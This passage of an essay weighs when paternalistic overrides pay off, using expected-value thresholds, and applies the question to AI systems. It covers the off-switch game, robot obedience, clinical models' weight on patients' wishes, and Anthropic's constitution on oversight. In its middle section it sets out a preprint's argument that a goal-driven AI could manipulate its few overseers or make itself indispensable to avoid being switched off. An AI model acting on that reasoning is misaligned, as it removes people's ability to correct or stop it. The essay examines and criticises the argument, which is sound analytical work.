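If the possible gain and loss are equal, the override has to be right more than half the time. If the loss would be nine times the gain, it has to be right more than 90% of the time:

9 ÷ (1 + 9) = 90%

The rule also works in reverse. A seat belt briefly annoys a driver and may save his life. If the benefit were a hundred times as large as the annoyance, a seat-belt law would be worth having even if there were only a 2% chance that belts worked.

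In terms of odds, the same rule is that the ratio of gain to loss must exceed the odds of failure. With 13 failures to 8 successes, an override that is typical of the record is worth trying only if the gain would be more than about 1.6 times the loss. Across the corrected range, that threshold runs from 0.4 to 3.25 times the loss. An official with good evidence about her own case can do better than the typical figure, but her confidence alone isn't good evidence, since most of the people who ran the failures were confident too.

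This version of the rule leaves out the cost of being overridden, which a person pays even when the override turns out well. If that cost is C, the threshold becomes

*p* > (L + C) ÷ (G + L)

If a correct override gains 10, a wrong one loses 10, and being overridden does 2 of harm either way (C), the override has to be right 60% of the time to break even. Without C, the threshold would be 50%. Dax Cowart would have put C very high.

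Counting failures without weighing them can be misleading. The Great Leap Forward and the American seat-belt device each count as one failure, although the first killed millions of people and the second only annoyed drivers. Suppose a government overrides its people ten times. Nine of the overrides each leave them 1 unit better off, and the tenth leaves them 50 units worse off. The government is right 90% of the time, but its people end up 41 units worse off. Another government is wrong six times out of ten, and its people lose 1 unit each time. They gain 3 units from each of the other four overrides, so they end up 6 units better off.

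Extreme cases also make any average unreliable. Omitting the Great Leap Forward from a list of overrides would make overrides look far less dangerous, and omitting the eradication of smallpox would make them look far less useful. A planner who cannot rule out an extreme loss should therefore give it more weight than its rarity in the record suggests, particularly if her plan shares features, such as control over people's food, with the cases that led to one.

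How long a mistake lasts can matter more than how likely it is. Imagine a policy that would bring people a benefit of 1 a year for twenty years if it is right, so that G is 20, and would cost them 3 a year if it is wrong. If critics can speak and officials will stop the policy after one bad year, L is 3, and the policy needs only a 13% chance of being right:

3 ÷ (20 + 3) ≈ 13%

If nobody can stop it for twenty years, L is 60 and the same policy needs a 75% chance:

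60 ÷ (20 + 60) = 75%

The first version would be worth trying at the record's 38% success rate, but the second would not. No later correction can reduce L for a lobotomy, a sterilisation or a death.

Leaving people alone can also have permanent results. Mill's officer on the bridge cannot wait to see whether the man falls, and more people would have died if officials had delayed in the last villages with smallpox. In such cases the irreversible loss counts toward G, because the override would prevent it. But most planners are not in that position. Britain, for example, gave its seat-belt law a three-year trial, which limited the possible losses if the law had proved a mistake.

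## What the record implies for AI systems that claim to know better

The 62% failure rate comes from 26 programmes, all run by people. Some researchers have proposed AI systems that would attempt something similar by acting on what people would want if they understood more. How far the rate applies to such a system depends on why the human planners failed and whether an AI would fail for the same reasons.

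### A goal built on better-informed wishes

The best-known proposal is *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, by the American AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004). In his example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, not knowing that the diamond is in box B. Giving him box A does what he said without helping him. Yudkowsky called the wish for box B Fred's "volition", which is close to Railton's account of what a fully informed person would want for himself. He proposed that a very powerful AI should work out what everyone would want if they knew more, thought faster and were closer to the people they wish they were, and should act where those improved wishes agree. A strong, settled wish among 10% of people could outweigh a weak and confused one among 60%.

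Yudkowsky saw the danger. He wrote that humans have too strong a tendency to interfere in other people's lives "for their own good", and that if Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, his friends should accept his answer. He thought a machine needed different precautions:

- The AI needs much wider and more predictable agreement to make something happen than to prevent it. If people's distant future selves would probably treasure cheesecake for reasons nobody today can understand, the AI should not fill people's lives with cheesecake, but it might stop them from destroying what they have.
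- The AI does not guess when people's extrapolated wishes are too contradictory or unpredictable. It leaves the question open and calls a programmer, suspends itself or shuts down.

No planner in the historical record accepted limits as strict as these. But the heavily weighted "no" comes from improved selves that the AI has calculated, and living people may disagree with them. Lukács's imputed class consciousness could likewise differ from what workers actually thought. The shutdown rule would catch a confused calculation, but not one that was clear and mistaken.

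In *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)* (2008), Yudkowsky suggested that evolution may have disposed humans to seize power in the sincere belief that they will use it for the group, and then to use it for themselves. People with this disposition would feel righteous whether or not they were right, so the feeling is weak evidence that they are. Yudkowsky's rule was "do not cheat to seize power", even when doing so would benefit the tribe.

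He exempted well-designed AIs because he saw corruption by power as a biological adaptation that would not appear in their code by itself. The exemption is harder to apply to today's language models, which learn from human writing and may pick up human habits of self-justification. Corruption also explains only some of the historical failures. The officials who moved the Inukjuak families seem mostly to have been mistaken about them and uninterested in their objections.

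The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has compared the ambition to steer the future by good values to communism and to the high modernism that Scott described. The resemblance is more in the planners' attitude than in their methods, particularly in how little they respected what already existed.

### When an AI has reason to wait for permission

Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *The Off-Switch Game*, worked out when a robot would want a person to be able to turn it off. The robot is considering an action that is worth U to the person, but it is unsure what U is. It has three options:

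- If it acts at once, the person gets E[U], the average of the possible values weighted by their probabilities.
- If it switches itself off, she gets 0.
- If it proposes the action and waits, a rational person who knows U will allow the action when U is positive and stop it otherwise. On average she gets E[max(U, 0)].

Waiting is never worse than the better of the other two options, max(E[U], 0), because the person lets good actions go ahead and blocks bad ones.

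Suppose an AI that manages a woman's finances is considering selling her house. It estimates an 80% chance that the sale would leave her 10 better off and a 20% chance that it would leave her 30 worse off.

Selling at once: (0.8 × 10) − (0.2 × 30) = 2

Asking her first: (0.8 × 10) + (0.2 × 0) = 8

She may answer wrongly, though. If she makes a mistake with probability *e*, whether the sale is good or bad for her, asking is worth

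8(1 − *e*) − 6*e* = 8 − 14*e*

which falls to 2 when *e* is about 43%. She could be wrong two times in five and the AI should still ask.

This result comes from the AI's own doubt. If it were 99% sure that the sale was good, selling at once would be worth 9.6, and asking would be worth less than that if she erred more than about 3% of the time. Selling without asking would then be reasonable, provided the 99% was accurate. But if the true figure is 80% and she errs 10% of the time, the overconfident AI still sells without asking, and she gets 2 on average instead of the 6.6 she would get if it asked. Like the break-even rule for overrides, the calculation is only as reliable as the probabilities used in it.

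*Should Robots Be Obedient?* (Smitha Milli and colleagues, 2017) showed that when people are not perfectly rational, a robot that infers their preferences and acts on them can do better than one that follows every order. But it performs less well when it has a wrong model of what the person cares about or of how rational she is. Milli and her colleagues concluded that robots should err on the side of obedience.

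Suppose the AI's model of the woman includes the price of the house and the cost of repairs, but not the fact that her brother lives next door. The German foresters' tables left out the undergrowth in much the same way. Unlike a forest, the woman can object, but her refusal to sell will look like a mistake to the AI. If the AI concludes that she is irrational, it will give her next refusal even less weight.

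### Reasons to expect the same failures, and reasons not to

An AI system could explain away objections as easily as a party could. No one can test the claim "you would want this if you understood" unless someone says beforehand what would count as evidence against it. Developers can at least test a system's predictions against people's own answers, as researchers did with the predictions of patients' relatives. But a good score would not show that the system can predict what people would say if they were wiser.

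An assistant that someone talks to every day might also change what she wants, as the Chinese textbooks did with students. Her later approval would then be induced endorsement. *Positive Alignment* usefully distinguishes guidance that a user has authorised, to bring her actions closer to her own goals, from goals that others set for her. Her authorisation is better evidence if she gave it before the influence began, as Odysseus did.

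The historical overrides also needed many people to carry them out, and some refused. José Sobral Cid, for example, stopped sending patients to Moniz for lobotomies. Automated systems could do the work of police officers, clerks and doctors, who would then have no chance to refuse.

However, an AI may have much more information than any district officer could, and may be able to predict much more. Some of the worst errors in the record were factual, such as grain quotas based on harvests from two or more years earlier. Better forecasting would plausibly have prevented them, though it would help less with disputes about goals. There is also still little evidence that AI can predict an individual's wishes, as the work on patients' preferences showed.

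An AI has no career to protect or social class to favour, which removes one reason Mao's officials inflated their harvest figures. But the participants in the Cologne experiment had no such interests at stake either, and many still imposed their own ideals. The company that trains an AI also has its own interests.

*The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026), a single-author preprint, suggests that an AI could acquire an interest simply by having a goal. It considers a capable system that treats its goal as settled. Whatever the goal is, people who can change it or switch the system off might stop the system from achieving it. If the goal is human welfare, killing or harming people would defeat it. But the system could keep everyone well and still make sure that people never switch it off, for instance by influencing them or making itself indispensable.

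Clark's argument depends on how few people can switch an AI system off. Suppose ten people oversee a system that serves ten million and counts everyone's welfare equally. Even if manipulating the ten completely ruined their lives, total welfare would fall by only a millionth. By that measure, manipulating them would be justified if escaping their control raised total welfare by more than a millionth.

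This result assumes, among other things, that welfare simply adds up across people, that the harm stays with the overseers and, most importantly, that the system sees no value in being corrected. Clark accepts that a system unsure of its goal would defer under conditions like those in the off-switch game, and that people dispute how many real systems have settled goals. The argument therefore doesn't predict what any particular AI will do, but it does show why sincere concern for people's welfare would not be enough to protect their control. The Inukjuak families had the kind of empty veto that Clark describes. They had a recorded promise that they could go home but no means of travelling.

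### What clinical models do with patients' wishes

The most attractive argument for treating AI differently is that it can ask each person. Mao's planners could not consult 650 million people one by one, but a chatbot could. Asking helps only if the answers change what the system does. Two studies from 2026 measured whether they do in medicine.

In *The Value Sensitivity Gap*, Basu (2026) gave four language models two cases based on the notes of American patients on Medicaid, the public insurance for people with low incomes. One patient had cancer and the other had chest pain. Each model saw each case once with no statement of what the patient valued and once with each of twelve such statements, such as a preference for quality of life over length of life, for a total of 104 trials. In each trial, the model recommended treatment and scored how aggressive its recommendation was, from 1 to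 5.

| Model | Score with no stated wishes | Average shift after a stated wish, as a share of the largest possible | Shifts in the expected direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.0 | 27% | 100% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 2.0 | 18% | 75% |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.5 | 16% | 75% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.0 | 13% | 62.5% |

Every model acknowledged the patient's values every time. Basu concludes that a model can reassure a doctor that it has considered the patient's wishes when its advice has hardly changed. The advice shifted by 0.5 to 1.1 points out of a possible 4 on his index, which is 13 to 27% of the maximum, not the 3 to 7% he states in his text.

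The study is a pilot. Basu ran each combination once, and nobody checked the models' scores against a clinician's judgment. A small shift can be appropriate, because some treatments for chest pain are sensible whatever the patient prefers. Instructing GPT-5.2 to list the patient's values before reasoning did not make it more responsive. Making it score each treatment against those values seemed to help a little, but the gain was not statistically significant.

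*Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (Chandak, Alkin and colleagues, 2026) used 50 dilemmas in which both options were medically reasonable. In one, a doctor had to decide whether to hold a psychiatric patient involuntarily or let the patient go. Each case described what the patient, or whoever was deciding for the patient, wanted. The researchers gave every case to 12 models ten times each, and to 25 American physicians once.

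The physicians often disagreed, and in 24 of the 50 cases no more than 70% of them chose the same option. A typical model gave the same answer at least nine times out of ten in 82% of the cases, and it was no less consistent where the physicians were divided. The models did respond to content, since reversing a case's ethical content changed 23% of their decisions, while rewording it changed fewer than 9% on average.

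Chandak and colleagues then used these choices to estimate how much weight the physicians and models gave to four principles: respecting the patient's wishes, doing good, avoiding harm and being fair. The physicians as a group gave the patient's wishes about 44% of the weight. Eight models fell within the range covering nearly all the individual physicians, but GPT-5.2, Grok 4, Kimi K2 and Perplexity Sonar Pro gave the patient's wishes only 6 to 13%. These percentages depend on how the researchers labelled each option. When other physicians relabelled the cases, the top-ranked principle changed for half the models, though mostly the same models remained furthest from the physicians. The 25 physicians were volunteers, mainly from academic hospitals.

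Both studies are about advice, which a patient can ignore, so neither measures overriding. But they suggest that an AI that asks people what they want may still give the answer little weight.

The consistency that Chandak and colleagues found also makes errors harder to discover. A doctor with unusual views affects only her own patients, who can get a second opinion, while a popular model would repeat its judgment to everyone who uses it. Emanuel and colleagues could measure the harm from doubtful psychiatric holds in Allegheny County only because physicians disagreed about whom to hold. If one model had decided all 16,630 cases by the same rule, similar patients would have received the same decision, and the researchers would have had no comparison group. A hospital that used such a model could keep a comparison group by assigning some doubtful cases at random, as the OCTET trial did with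 community treatment orders.

### What Anthropic asks of its models

In January 2026 Anthropic published *Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith), a long statement of how it wants its Claude models to behave. According to Azar (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution*, the company uses it directly in training, including to rank the models' answers. In it, Anthropic asks the models to put human oversight ahead of their other values for now. A model may argue with an instruction or refuse to take part in something it finds wrong, but it should not lie, sabotage its work or try to escape in order to stop people from correcting it or shutting it down, "even if Claude is confident in its reasoning".

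Their main reason is that training is imprecise. A model could have bad values without knowing it, and nobody can yet check reliably. They compare four possibilities:

| | Model accepts oversight | Model resists oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Good values | People lose a little | People may avoid catastrophe, but by luck |
| Bad values | People can prevent the harm | The result could be a catastrophe |

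Askell and Carlsmith also explain why a model that seems to have discovered a serious fraud should be slow to act alone. It may not know the context, cannot always check the evidence or consult a colleague, and may be being tricked. It could also repeat the same mistake across many conversations. They say a model should become more suspicious when it meets a persuasive argument for crossing one of its fixed limits.

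The models should respect ordinary users' right to make decisions about their own lives. If a programmer wants a bug fixed in a way the model thinks unwise, the model should say so and then try to fix the bug her way. The models should also care about users' long-term wellbeing without being paternalistic, and these aims can conflict. Askell and Carlsmith discuss a user who says she is a nurse and asks about overdoses. Answering could harm someone at risk, while refusing could be paternalistic towards a real nurse. They think the model should answer unless something in the context makes her claim implausible.

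One objection is that this is too much deference, because a model with sound values would sometimes be right to resist and the constitution asks it not to. Askell and Carlsmith concede that they may be imposing controls they would regret if they could verify that a model was trustworthy. They also accept that a model should not undermine oversight even to prevent someone else's biological weapons attack.

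Whether deference is good also depends on who receives it. Anthropic's official decision-making processes have the final say on questions of safety, and the people affected by a model's actions have no formal part in them. The University of Oxford's *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article* credits the company with being open, including about generally putting its own interests ahead of users'. The constitution's main protection against a bad overseer is the model's freedom to refuse. Askell and Carlsmith want models to refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, seize power illegitimately, as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters.

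The opposite objection is that a model that may refuse on ethical grounds still acts on its own idea of what is good. A refusal can be paternalistic, since withholding information can count as interference on Dworkin's definition. A fully obedient model would avoid this, but it would help an official move families out of their homes. Askell and Carlsmith place their models closer to obedience than they think ideal in the long run, and expect to allow more independence as trust grows. Much then depends on who decides that a model has earned that trust, and on what evidence. The officials in charge of the High Arctic relocation judged their own project, and for years reported that it was going well.
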